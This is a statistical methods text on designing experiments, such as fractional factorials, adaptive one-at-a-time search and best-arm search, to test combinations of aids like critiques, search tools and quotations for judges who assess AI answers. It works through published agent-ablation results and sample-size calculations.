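Whether these aliases matter depends on which interactions the team expects. The plan for how each aid should help listed three expected interactions between these aids: the search tool with the critique, with the quotations and with the confidence score. Each belongs to a different alias pair, so eight cells are enough to estimate all three if the critique, quotations and confidence score don't interact with one another. The team can't check that condition using data from the eight cells. A team that has no idea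 which pairs will interact should run all sixteen.

### Five aids in sixteen cells

With five aids, half of the full factorial is enough to separate every pair from every other pair. Add a fifth aid, E, a list of questions for the judge to research, and set E = ABCD. (Judges see the AI system's answer in every cell, so the confidence score always has something to refer to.)

| Cell | Critique (A) | Search (B) | Quotations (C) | Confidence (D) | Research questions (E) |
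|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | on |
| 2 | on | off | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off | off | off |
| 4 | on | on | off | off | on |
| 5 | off | off | on | off | off |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 7 | off | on | on | off | on |
| 8 | on | on | on | off | off |
| 9 | off | off | off | on | off |
| 10 | on | off | off | on | on |
| 11 | off | on | off | on | on |
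| 12 | on | on | off | on | off |
| 13 | off | off | on | on | on |
| 14 | on | off | on | on | off |
| 15 | off | on | on | on | off |
| 16 | on | on | on | on | on |

The defining relation is now 1 = ABCDE. Multiplying by AB gives AB = CDE, so critique × search is aliased with the interaction among the other three aids. The same holds for all ten pairs, and each main effect is aliased with the interaction among the other four aids. If interactions among three or more aids are negligible, the sixteen cells give clean estimates of all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions.

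This half contains the full package but not the cell with no aids. Setting E = −ABCD gives the other half, which contains the cell with no aids but not the full package, and separates effects equally well. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers* describes a trial for people caring for relatives with dementia that also uses such a half, with 16 of 32 conditions and no group that receives only the usual care. A team that needs both cells can run either half and add the missing one.

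The choice of generator matters as much as the number of cells. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of course notes, describes an experiment on five stages of heat treatment for springs that also runs sixteen of 32 combinations, but uses the relation 1 = BCDE. This relation aliases BC with DE, BD with CE and BE with CD, but every pair that includes A is aliased only with a four-factor interaction. This can make sense if only A's interactions matter, but a team that wants to estimate all ten pairs should use ABCDE.

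Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a full factorial of 32 cells, switching five components of an AI agent on and off while it answered questions that require combining facts from several documents. These components help an agent produce answers rather than help a judge assess them, but the effects are calculated the same way. The table compares the main effects from all 32 cells with those from the 16-cell half fraction that E = ABCD would have selected. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely each answer's words match the correct answer.

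| Component | Main effect, 32 cells | Main effect, 16 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.162 | +0.158 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| Reflection | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.033 | −0.051 |

Half the cells give effects with the same signs as the full design and almost the same ranking. Only reasoning and reflection swap places, and both effects are close to zero. A developer using either design would keep the tool, drop memory and planning, and expect little from reasoning or reflection. In Liu's ten repeats, tool use alone scored 0.233 and tool use with reasoning and reflection scored 0.220, a difference that could easily be chance.

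The half design estimates the interactions less accurately. It puts planning × memory at +0.067, but the full data put it at only +0.018. The estimates differ because the half design cannot separate planning × memory from its alias, tool use × reasoning × reflection, which is the largest interaction Liu reports. Adding either reasoning or reflection alone made the tool-using agent worse, but adding both brought it almost back to its original score.

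Some of that three-way interaction was probably luck. With tool use on, the interaction between reasoning and reflection was +0.126 in the run that covered all 32 cells, but only +0.045 in the averages over ten repeats. Still, a surprising two-way interaction in a sixteen-cell design may really be a three-way interaction.

### Resolution and screening

A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product in its defining relation. ABCD has four letters, so the eight-cell design for four aids has resolution IV, and the ABCDE design has resolution V.

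- **Resolution III:** main effects are aliased with pairs.
- **Resolution IV:** main effects are clear of pairs, but some pairs are aliased with each other.
- **Resolution V:** main effects and pairs are all clear of one another, and are aliased only with interactions of three or more aids.

| Aids | Full factorial | Cells for resolution V or higher | Cells for resolution IV | Cells for resolution III |
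|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |

(Where a fraction can't reach the stated resolution, the table gives the full factorial. Four aids in eight cells reach resolution IV, so there is no reason to settle for III.)

Five aids work particularly well because sixteen cells are enough for resolution V. With six aids, sixteen cells give resolution IV, and the fifteen two-aid interactions share seven estimates. A team that expects only three or four interactions can often assign the aids to the design's letters so that no two of them share an estimate.

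A resolution III design is risky whenever two aids overlap. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for an AI agent that translates mathematical theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The tools were feedback from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and draft translations by a specialised model. The agent attempted 400 theorems with each combination, and a translation counted as faithful only if two AI judges agreed that it was.

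The draft-translation tool made almost no difference, with a main effect of +0.9 points. But a team that had run only four of the eight cells would have reached a different conclusion:

| Cells | Faithful with the drafts (%) | Faithful without (%) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one tool, or all three | 42.5 | 47.1 | −4.6 |
| No tools, or exactly two | 47.4 | 40.9 | +6.5 |
| All eight | 44.9 | 44.0 | +0.9 |

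Each set of four is a proper resolution III fraction, but the drafts look harmful in one and useful in the other because the other two tools interact. Search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and about 1 point with it, an interaction of −11.1. In a resolution III design, half of that interaction, 5.6 points, is subtracted from the estimate for the drafts in one fraction and added to it in the other.

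Plackett-Burman designs also mix interactions into main effects, but they spread each interaction across more main effects in smaller amounts. Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published them in 1946, and the number of cells is a multiple of four rather than a power of two. According to *Plackett-Burman Designs*, part of the manual for the design software pyDOE, twelve cells can test up to eleven factors. With twelve cells, each pairwise interaction shifts the estimated main effect of every aid outside the pair by a sixth of the interaction, compared with half in an ordinary resolution III design. An interaction of −13.9 points, the size of the overlap between a critique and a larger judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, would shift the estimated effect of every other aid by 2.3 points, up for some and down for others.

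Each leak is small, but there are many of them. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives an example with ten factors in which one pair is partly aliased with 28 other pairs. It concludes that the analyst has to assume that only main effects matter. These designs are intended for screening, which NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the American standards agency, describes as cutting a long list of factors to between two and five. That is useful for a team with ten possible wordings or layouts of an aid, but it is a poor way to choose among aids that seem likely to duplicate one another, because overlap between two aids can make a third look better or worse than it is.

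### Adding cells to separate aliased effects

If a resolution III design gives a puzzling main effect, the standard remedy is a foldover, in which the team runs a second set of cells that mirrors the first, with every aid switched from on to off or off to on. The two fractions in Zhang and colleagues' data mirror each other. Averaging their estimates of the drafts' effect, −4.6 and +6.5, cancels the interaction and gives the correct +0.9.

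To extend the eight-cell design for four aids, the team has to switch just one aid, the same one in every cell. This produces the eight missing cells and completes the full factorial. Taking the mirror image would only repeat the original eight cells, because the mirror image of a cell with two aids on is another cell with two aids on.

Four extra cells can be enough to separate the aliased interactions. These are the missing cells that contain one chosen aid. If that aid is the critique, they are the critique alone and the three cells that combine it with two other aids. The original eight cells give the sum of the critique × search and quotations × confidence interactions. The new cells let the analyst calculate the difference between the two and so solve for both. The same works for the other two aliased pairs, so twelve cells separate all six two-aid interactions as long as no three aids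 interact. The estimates are less precise than those from an equally large experiment spread over sixteen cells.

Results can also drift between two batches, for instance because judges gain practice or a company updates its model. Repeating a few of the original cells in the second batch shows whether this has happened.

### Are most interactions small?

Every fraction relies on assumptions about effects it can't estimate separately, and statisticians usually base these assumptions on three regularities. Sparsity means only a few effects are large. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than pairwise interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. Heredity means two factors are more likely to interact if they have substantial main effects.

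In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) checked sparsity, hierarchy and heredity against 113 sets of results from published factorial experiments. They counted an effect as active if it stood out clearly from the many small effects in the same data. About 41% of main effects were active, compared with about 11% of pairwise interactions. This supports hierarchy, and supports sparsity for interactions but hardly for main effects. Heredity held up very well. A pair's interaction was active in about a third of cases when both factors had active main effects, in 4–5% when only one did, and in about half a percent when neither did.

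Even if only 11% of pairs interact, an experiment with several aids has a substantial chance of containing an active interaction, because the number of pairs grows quickly. Four aids form six pairs, so if each pair had an independent 11% chance of interacting, about half of all four-aid experiments would contain at least one active interaction. With five aids and ten pairs, the share would be about 69%. The figure of one in three for pairs of active factors may be more relevant, because aids that reach a factorial test have usually shown some promise already.

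The survey also covers physical and engineering experiments, and there is one sign that oversight aids behave differently. Li and colleagues found that most active interactions were synergistic, meaning that when experimenters chose the settings that raised the outcome, the interaction raised it further. But in the experiments on oversight aids described so far, most estimated interactions in accuracy were negative. Explanations overlapped with source passages, critiques with better judges, and top-2 assistance with sharing the work. There is good reason to expect overlap here, because accuracy has a ceiling and aids often supply the same information.

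Hierarchy looks weaker too. In Elasky and colleagues' data with the original prompt, the main effect of a critique was about 11.6 points and that of a larger judge about 7. Their interaction was −13.9, or −7 on the halved scale that such surveys normally use, which matches the larger judge's main effect in magnitude. Zhang and colleagues' tools fit the regularities better. The two tools that overlapped heavily, compiler feedback and search, also had the largest main effects (32.3 and 6.8 points).

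Liu concludes that the agent components combine almost additively, since the five main effects explain 91.6% of the variation between the 32 cells and adding all ten pairwise interactions raises this only to 93.7%. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, partly because agents without the tool also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The other four main effects explain less than half of the remaining 14%. The rest is a mixture of interactions and noise, which can't be separated with one run of 100 questions per cell. Liu's result is therefore much weaker evidence that the other four components combine additively than that tool use had a large effect, for which the evidence is good.

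Heredity is the most useful of the three regularities for reading a fractional design, because it helps identify which of two aliased interactions is more likely. It fails when an aid helps in one setting and harms in another, because the two simple effects cancel and leave a small main effect. Kim and colleagues' estimates for explanations with and without sources followed this pattern, so an analyst who relied on heredity would have looked for the interaction elsewhere.

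### An eight-cell test of four agent components

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) is a recent example of the D = ABC design in use. The researchers built SIGA, a set of add-ons that help an AI coding agent write input files for scientific simulators. It has four components:

- **Retrieval (R)** lets the agent search the simulator's documentation by meaning.
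- **Stop hook (S)** prevents the agent from finishing until its files pass a format check.
- **Validator (X)** lets the agent run the same check whenever it wants.
- **Memory (M)** adds a short cheatsheet to the agent's instructions.

Each of the eight cells ran three times on seventeen tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's files resemble the reference files.

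| Components | Score | Components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | R + S | 0.857 |
| S + X | 0.917 | R + X | 0.893 |
| S + M | 0.919 | R + M | 0.885 |
| X + M | 0.921 | All four | 0.885 |

Every cell in the right-hand half includes retrieval and scores lower than every cell in the left-hand half. The main effect of retrieval is −0.037. The validator (+0.011), memory (+0.008) and stop hook (−0.008) make little difference. The standard error of each effect, estimated from the spread between runs, is about 0.009, so only the harm from retrieval is clear.

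The researchers gave retrieval and the stop hook as an example of an interaction that one-at-a-time tests would miss, but their fractional design can't isolate it either. Their generator gives the defining relation 1 = RSXM, so R × S is aliased with X × M, R × X with S × M, and R × M with S × X. The paper correctly states that main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, but it doesn't mention that the two-factor interactions are aliased with each other.

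The eight scores give these sums, on the scale Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00:

- R × S plus X × M: about −0.02
- R × X plus S × M: about +0.01
- R × M plus S × X: close to 0

Each sum has a standard error of about 0.018, so none is distinguishable from zero. Large interactions could still cancel within these sums, though nothing suggests that they do. Heredity makes cancellation somewhat less likely, because retrieval is the only component with a clear main effect and its three possible interactions fall into three different sums.

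Separating the pairs would have taken little extra work. The researchers also ran S + X + M, which is one of the eight missing cells. Three more (S alone, R + S + X and R + S + M) would have completed the twelve-cell design described above. Alternatively, they could have spread their original 24 runs over all sixteen cells, with two runs in half of them and one in the rest. The standard errors of the main effects would have been only about 6% larger. But they couldn't have measured how much a configuration varies between runs if they ran it only once, and they were particularly interested in reliability.

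The main effects favour X + M, because the stop hook (S) had a slightly negative estimated effect on these tasks. X + M was already in the fraction and had the highest score of its eight combinations. S + X + M was mistakenly chosen as the combination that the main effects predicted to be best.

The study's main result comes from ten harder tasks, on which it ran only four combinations of these components. The bare agent scored 0.720, X + M scored 0.768, S + X scored 0.781 and S + X + M scored 0.783. X + M achieved most of the improvement without the stop hook, which the paper describes as the dominant component on GEOS. X + M also cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.081 to 0.005. The validator was on in all three improved combinations, so we can't tell from these four cells which component caused the improvement.

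The same eight-cell design worked much better on OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow. Over thirty tasks, the stop hook raised the average score by 0.168, and no other component changed it by more than 0.007. The four cells with a stop hook scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without scored between 0.681 and 0.697, a gap too large for any plausible alias to explain. The largest sum of pairs was −0.034, for S × M plus R × X. By the heredity principle, S × M is the more likely source, since the stop hook is the only component with a large effect. If so, memory raised the score by about 0.010 without the stop hook and lowered it by about 0.024 with it. Each cell ran only once, so this difference may be noise.

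A third test, on the molecular simulator LAMMPS, used six of the sixteen cells, which don't form a balanced fraction. Memory was on in every cell except the bare agent. The paper reports that with a DeepSeek model, memory had the largest main effect, +2.13 on a ten-point scale. That figure is the average of the five cells with add-ons (6.69) minus the score of the bare agent (4.56), so it includes whatever the other components contributed. The six cells do allow a fair estimate of retrieval's effect when memory and the stop hook are on. Retrieval then added 0.56 points without the validator and 1.78 with it. Both figures are very uncertain because the test had only nine tasks and a single run.

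## When testing one aid at a time is the better choice

A factorial design spreads judgments over many packages, most of which the team will never use. If the team has already chosen a package and only wants to know whether it can drop one aid, a smaller test is better.

### Dropping one aid from a fixed package

Suppose judges will have a critique, a search tool, quotations and a confidence score, and the team doubts that the score is worth including. It can collect 600 judgments with the full package and 600 without the score. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, the same as for a main effect in a sixteen-cell factorial with 1,200 judgments, but the team has only two conditions to set up. The comparison also measures what the team needs to know, which is the effect of adding the score to the other three aids. The factorial's main effect would average the score's effect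 over eight combinations of those aids, seven of which the team's judges will never use.

That average can be misleading. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the later debate speeches helped the Gemini judge little once it had a critique. Their main effect on its errors, about 3 points, might justify using them, but a team that always supplies a critique would gain less than a point from them.

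Leave-one-out tests are already routine in AI research. Abramovich and Chechik (2025) report in *AblationBench* that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. They also found that, of 230 ablations collected from 83 papers, 41% removed a component and the rest modified one. Modifying an aid can be more informative than removing it. For example, replacing a critique with an equally long summary of the answer would show whether judges benefit from the criticism itself or just from having more to read.

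When two aids duplicate each other, removing either one alone looks harmless, so a team should drop only one aid and test the smaller package before dropping another. The team should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. With a standard error of 2.9 points, a measured loss of zero is compatible with a true loss of more than 5 points.

The result of a one-at-a-time test applies only to the conditions tested, but the presence of other aids may not be the most important condition to vary. Krishnamachari advises engineers to test several operating conditions because the most important effects in systems work are usually interactions between a method and those conditions. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, an explanation helped far more on logic questions than on visual puzzles. A team that repeats a leave-one-out test on three kinds of task could therefore learn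 more than one that runs a large factorial experiment on a single kind.

### What a main effect means

Economists have raised an objection to how researchers analyse factorials. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, distinguish two regression models. With A and B equal to 1 when an aid is on and 0 when it is off, these are:

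- **Long:** Y = a + bA + cB + d(A × B)
- **Short:** Y = a + bA + cB

In the long model, b is the effect of A when B is off (Y10 − Y00), and d is the interaction. The short model has no interaction term, so its estimate of A's effect includes part of d. If all four cells are the same size, the short model estimates b + d/2.

In the invented example where debate and search add 20 points together and nothing separately, the short model's estimate of each aid's effect is 10 points. With 200 judgments per cell, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so each estimate would typically be clearly significant even though neither aid does anything on its own.

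Muralidharan and colleagues examined 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the short model, and more than half of the results from those experiments lost statistical significance once the analysis included interactions.

The reanalysis shows that much of the published evidence depended on assuming that there was no interaction. It doesn't show how often that assumption was wrong, or that more than half of the findings were false. A finding can lose significance in the long model even if the true interaction is zero, because in a balanced 2×2 design the standard error of b is 1.4 times as large in the long model as in the short one. A result 2.5 standard errors from zero in the short model would therefore be only about 1.8 from zero in the long model.

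Whether the short model is biased depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Because b + d/2 is the main effect, Muralidharan and colleagues' criticism applies when a researcher presents a main effect as the effect of a treatment compared with doing nothing. The main effect is useful, for example, to a company that sells a critique tool to many customers, half of whom also have a search tool. If 90% of them had one, the company would need b + 0.9d instead. A team with one fixed package needs either b or b + d, not an average of the two.

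Unequal cell sizes can also bias the short model's estimate of an average effect. In *Factorial Experiments, Conjoints, AMEs, and AMCEs*, Pepinsky simulated a treatment that lowered the outcome by 2 without a second treatment and raised it by 2 with it, so its average effect was zero. He split one group of 500 people evenly between treated and untreated and the other 80 to 20. The short model often gave a significant negative effect. Its estimate averages about −0.44 in this set-up because the model gives more weight to the evenly split group. An oversight experiment could become similarly unbalanced if judges with more material to read drop out more often.

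Pepinsky recommends fitting the long model and then, if the average effect matters, averaging the simple effects. A factorial experiment provides the data for this, so Muralidharan and colleagues' objection is mainly to the analysis. It becomes an objection to the design when the team wants to compare each aid with the bare baseline, because the add-one test makes that comparison more precisely. With four aids and 1,200 judgments, the add-one test's standard error is 4.6 points, while the full factorial's is 5.8 even if the team assumes no three aids interact. The add-one test is clearly better if judges will only ever have one aid and the team has to choose which.

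### Keeping each improvement before trying the next

In an adaptive one-at-a-time search, the team keeps any aid that improves the score and tests the next aid on top of it, instead of returning to the bare baseline. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003), describe the procedure for on/off factors as follows:

1. Measure the score at a starting combination.
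2. Change one factor and measure again.
3. Keep the change if the new score is the best so far. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Do the same for each remaining factor.

Each new score is compared with the best score so far, not the previous run's score. With k aids, the search takes k + 1 runs, where a run is all the judgments collected with one package.

In an invented case where the search succeeds, the team tries a critique, a search tool and quotations in that order, and each run measures accuracy without error.

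| Run | Package tested | Accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No aids | 60 | Starting point |
| 2 | Critique | 72 | Keep the critique |
| 3 | Critique, search | 70 | Remove search |
| 4 | Critique, quotations | 76 | Keep the quotations |

The four untested packages score 70 (search), 64 (quotations), 74 (search and quotations) and 74 (all three), so the adaptive search has found the best package in half the runs of a full factorial. A resolution III fraction also takes four runs but does worse. The fraction that tests each aid alone and all three together estimates effects of +6 for the critique, +4 for search and −2 for quotations. A team that keeps the aids with positive effects would choose the critique and search, which score 70. Even the main effects from all eight cells are misleading, because all three are positive and the full package scores only 74. (A team with all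 eight scores could simply pick the highest.)

The order of testing matters a little. If the team tries the search tool first, it keeps the tool, finds that a critique adds nothing, and ends up with search and quotations at 74. The critique and the search tool overlap, but the team gets most of the available improvement whichever one it keeps. Overlap was also the most common kind of interaction in the experiments on oversight aids, which favours adaptive search.

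Now suppose the aids are debate and search, which again help only together, and a confidence score, which always adds 3 points. Starting from 60 with no aids, the team tries debate, sees no improvement and removes it. It then does the same with search. The confidence score raises accuracy to 63, and the team stops there, 20 points below the best package. Going through the list again would not help, because adding debate or search alone would still bring no improvement.

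Starting from the full package avoids this. The team begins with a score of 83, finds that removing any aid lowers it, and keeps all three. In the earlier case, a team that starts with every aid and removes one whenever accuracy does not fall ends at 74 or 76, depending on the order. This procedure also avoids the usual leave-one-out mistake with duplicate aids, because once one duplicate is gone, removing the other visibly lowers accuracy. The search can still get stuck, for example when judges have enough time only after the team removes two aids, because removing either one alone may look useless.

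### How often adaptive search wins

Frey and colleagues tested the method on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments, on systems ranging from welding to light bulbs. Because these experiments had measured every combination, they could look up what any search would have found. They simulated searches from random starting points, added different amounts of noise, and compared the results with those from resolution III fractions with the same number of runs.

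The table shows how far each method moved from the average combination (0%) towards the best one (100%). Noise is the standard deviation of one run's random error divided by the standard deviation of the scores across combinations. The first column gives the share of the variation between combinations that comes from interactions.

| Share from interactions | No noise: adaptive / fraction | Noise 0.4: adaptive / fraction | Noise 1.0: adaptive / fraction |
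|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100 / 99 | 94 / 94 | 69 / 75 |
| 10–25% | 96 / 90 | 86 / 86 | 64 / 70 |
| 25–50% | 86 / 67 | 77 / 63 | 56 / 50 |
| Over 50% | 80 / 39 | 72 / 37 | 59 / 35 |

Adaptive search did better with strong interactions at every noise level. With weaker interactions, it did better only when noise was low. (One sentence in the paper recommends it in such systems when noise is greater than 25%, but the paper's abstract and tables show the opposite.)

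In Elasky and colleagues' eight-cell experiment with critiques, judges and prompts, interactions account for about 23% of the variation and the standard deviation across cells is about 6 points, which corresponds to the second row. If a single judgment has a standard deviation of 50 points, the two methods tie at about 400 judgments per run, where the noise is 0.4. With 70 judgments per run, the noise is about 1.0 and the fraction is better. Adaptive search is therefore much more practical with AI judges, which can make thousands of judgments cheaply, than with people.

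Frey later explained the results in a lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), using a mathematical model of the procedure. With seven on/off factors and little noise, eight of the 128 possible runs achieve about 80% of the possible improvement. The search can benefit from interactions even though it can't estimate them. When the team switches on a new aid, the change in the score includes that aid's interactions with everything already switched on. If one of these is large and favourable, the score rises and the team keeps the aid without needing to know why. In the model, the search benefits from any given interaction more than half the time, and from the largest one up to 80% of the time. In a resolution III fraction, the same interaction distorts the estimate of another factor's main effect.

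In the model, when noise is as large as the main effects, the two methods perform equally well if interactions are about a quarter the size of the main effects. Frey says interactions of this size are typical in engineering. He also found that the starting combination matters much more than the order in which the team tries the factors. In a study of shaping sheet metal, engineers who had a 75% chance of guessing the better setting of each factor would get better results from adaptive search than from a factorial design, no matter how noisy the measurements were.

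These comparisons use a weak alternative to adaptive search, the resolution III fraction, which is a poor choice for overlapping aids. Frey acknowledges that some companies considered it too risky and ran larger fractions. The simulations also chose the fraction's settings from main effects alone, even when one of the tested combinations had scored higher. Frey and colleagues counted all the variation that main effects couldn't explain as interactions, though some of it was probably measurement error, so both the real interactions and the advantage of adaptive search may be smaller than they appear. None of the experiments had more than six factors, and none involved judging.

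An adaptive search also can't randomise the order of its runs, so anything that changes over time can look like the effect of an aid. Unaided workers in Jain and colleagues' study became more accurate between rounds. In an adaptive search, the same improvement might have led the team to keep a useless aid that it tested in a later round. Collecting new judgments on the current best package alongside each candidate prevents this, but it nearly doubles the number of judgments.

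An adaptive one-at-a-time search can stop early and still leave the team with a usable package of aids. Frey became interested in the method after auditing a farm equipment manufacturer that had planned about 30 experiments but could produce reports for only about five. Broken test equipment and deadlines had ended many of the others. Frey and colleagues note that most of the improvement in an adaptive search comes in the first half, whereas half of a fractional factorial may not be balanced enough to estimate any effect cleanly.

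Two extensions use a larger budget. Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) propose running several searches that differ in details such as the starting point, then combining their conclusions, so that one bad start is less likely to decide the result. Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, suggests using an adaptive search to set up and check an experiment before running a fractional factorial. About a fifth of the adaptive runs are also cells in the factorial. A team testing oversight aids could use the adaptive search to fix unreadable displays or faulty instructions before committing to a design, though it should reuse judgments only from runs whose materials did not change afterwards.

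### Looking only for the best package

A team may want to find the best package of aids without needing to know what each aid contributes. Statisticians call this problem best-arm search. Each package is an "arm", a term that comes from the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The team collects more judgments on the packages that look promising.

In a simple version called successive halving, the team divides its judgments equally among the remaining packages, drops the worse half, and repeats. With sixteen packages and 1,600 judgments, it could spend 400 in each of four rounds:

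| Round | Packages left | Judgments each | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

The two finalists have 375 judgments each, compared with 100 per cell in an evenly divided factorial, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.7 points instead of 7.1. But the team may well discard the best package in the first round. After 25 judgments each, a package that is truly 6 points better than another will score lower about a third of the time.

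A factorial analysis can overcome much of its disadvantage by pooling cells. With the same 1,600 judgments, each main effect has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the aids' effects roughly add up, choosing the aids with positive main effects is likely to find a good package more reliably than comparing sixteen packages as if they were unrelated. Best-arm search is more attractive when interactions are strong, or when many packages are bad enough to rule out after a few judgments. Other methods combine the two approaches by assuming that packages with similar aids will have similar scores, so a result for one package also changes the estimates for similar ones.

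The winning package's score will usually be too high, because a package is more likely to win if it was lucky. The team needs new judgments on new outputs to find out how good the package is. This applies to adaptive search too, especially if an AI judge sees the same questions in every run. Reusing questions removes a lot of noise from the comparisons, but the winning package may do better on those questions than on new ones.

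Best-arm search also leaves the team with little information to reuse. If the search tool later becomes unavailable, or a new model makes the critiques much better, the team knows which package used to be best but has only a few judgments on the packages it eliminated early.

### How little of the space a one-at-a-time test visits

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make a geometric argument against one-at-a-time testing in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer model's output depends on its inputs. Modellers often start with every input at a central value and vary them one at a time.

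Scale each of k inputs to run from 0 to 1, so that all possible combinations form a cube with k dimensions. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves at most half a unit along one axis. Every point it visits therefore lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which has this volume:

- π^(k/2) × (1/2)^k ÷ Γ(k/2 + 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ball fills 79% of the square with two inputs and 52% of the cube with three, but only 0.25% with ten. Saltelli (2016) concludes that a typical one-at-a-time analysis with ten inputs leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, and calls this "total blindness" about how the model behaves when all its inputs can vary.

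The percentage doesn't carry over directly to oversight aids, because an on/off aid has no central value and every package is a corner of the cube. An add-one test covers 11 of the 1,024 possible packages of ten aids, about 1%, and 5 of the 16 possible packages of four. A small fractional factorial also covers very few packages, so low coverage alone is not a reason to prefer one design over the other.

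The arrangement of the tested packages matters more. With five aids, the full package differs in four aids from the nearest condition in an add-one test. In the sixteen-cell half fraction, every untested package differs in just one aid from a tested one. Saltelli and Annoni's argument is therefore a strong reason not to use an add-one test to predict how a large package will perform. It is a weak objection to a leave-one-out test of a package the team already uses, because the team only wants to know about small changes to that package. The argument's strength against adaptive search falls between these two cases, because the search can move well away from its starting point but leaves most of the alternatives untested.

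### Conditions to check before choosing

One-at-a-time testing is a good choice in the following cases:

- **One aid is in doubt.** The team can list every other aid that judges will have, and does not expect the list to change soon. It should run a leave-one-out test with the full package as the baseline.
- **Judges will have only one aid.** An add-one test compares the candidates with no help and with one another, and the team never has to predict what a combination would do.
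- **The team wants a better package quickly.** Adaptive search is reasonable with six aids or fewer if each run finishes before the next must begin. The smallest effect worth finding should also be large compared with the standard error of one run. Foster reports that Cuthbert Daniel, a statistician who wrote about these methods in 1973, wanted a ratio of about 4, while Frey and colleagues' work suggests that 1.5 is enough. For a 6-point effect, that means about 1,100 or 160 judgments per run.
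- **Only the winner matters.** Best-arm search makes sense if the team can redirect judgments between rounds, has new outputs for a final check, and won't need to explain why the winner did better.

A factorial design is safer if different judges will have different sets of aids, if the team expects to add or replace aids later, or if it needs to know whether two particular aids work together.

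## How many judgments are needed and what they cost

It takes far more judgments to find out whether two aids work together than whether either one helps on average. Suppose a team spreads N judgments evenly over the cells of a factorial design. Each main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 judgments, so its standard error is 2s/√N, where s is again the standard deviation of a single judgment's score.

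The interaction, Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00, combines four averages. Each average covers N/4 judgments and has a variance of 4s²/N. Variances add even when we subtract the averages, so the total is 16s²/N and the standard error is 4s/√N, twice that of a main effect. The same formula applies to any two aids in a larger factorial, because each on/off combination of the pair gets a quarter of the judgments.

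The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as much data. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many judgments as detecting the main effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, treats the half-size interaction as a sensible default.

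### From standard errors to numbers of judgments

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect has a stated size. That size must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. If judges are right about 70% of the time, the standard deviation of a single judgment, s, is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 45.8 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point main effect with 80% power then takes (2.8 × 2 × 45.8 ÷ 5)² judgments, or about 2,600.

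| True size (points) | Judgments for a main effect | Judgments for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 660 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 2,600 | 10,500 |
| 2.5 | 10,500 | 42,000 |

These figures assume independent judgments. They rise by about a fifth if accuracy is near 50% and fall by more than half if it is near 90%. They also apply separately to each kind of output, so a team that wants to detect a 5-point change in over-reliance needs 2,600 judgments of wrong answers. If only a tenth of the answers are wrong, that means 26,000 judgments in all. Adding wrong answers to the test set greatly reduces this total.

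With 2,600 judgments, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point main effect but only about a 10% chance of detecting a 2.5-point interaction. Interaction estimates that reach significance would also be misleadingly large. In Gelman's simulation of this situation, such estimates average more than three times the true effect, and here they would average nearly 9 points.

Kim and colleagues' experiment had 2,464 judgments, close to the 2,600 in this example. The standard error of the interaction between explanations and sources was about 3.4 points, so the experiment had 80% power only for interactions of about 9.5 points or more. If the true value is the −4.3 they observed, a repeat of the same size would produce a significant interaction about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12,000 judgments from 1,500 people.

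The multiple of sixteen can be too high for aids that overlap heavily. In Gelman's examples, the average effect is always 20. If the effect is 25 in one setting and 15 in the other, the interaction is half the main effect and needs sixteen times the data. If the effects are 30 and 10, the interaction needs four times the data, and if they are 40 and 0, it needs the same amount as the main effect. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the interaction between a critique and a larger judge (−13.9 points) was larger in magnitude than the critique's main effect (11.6), so it needed only about 2.8 times the data.

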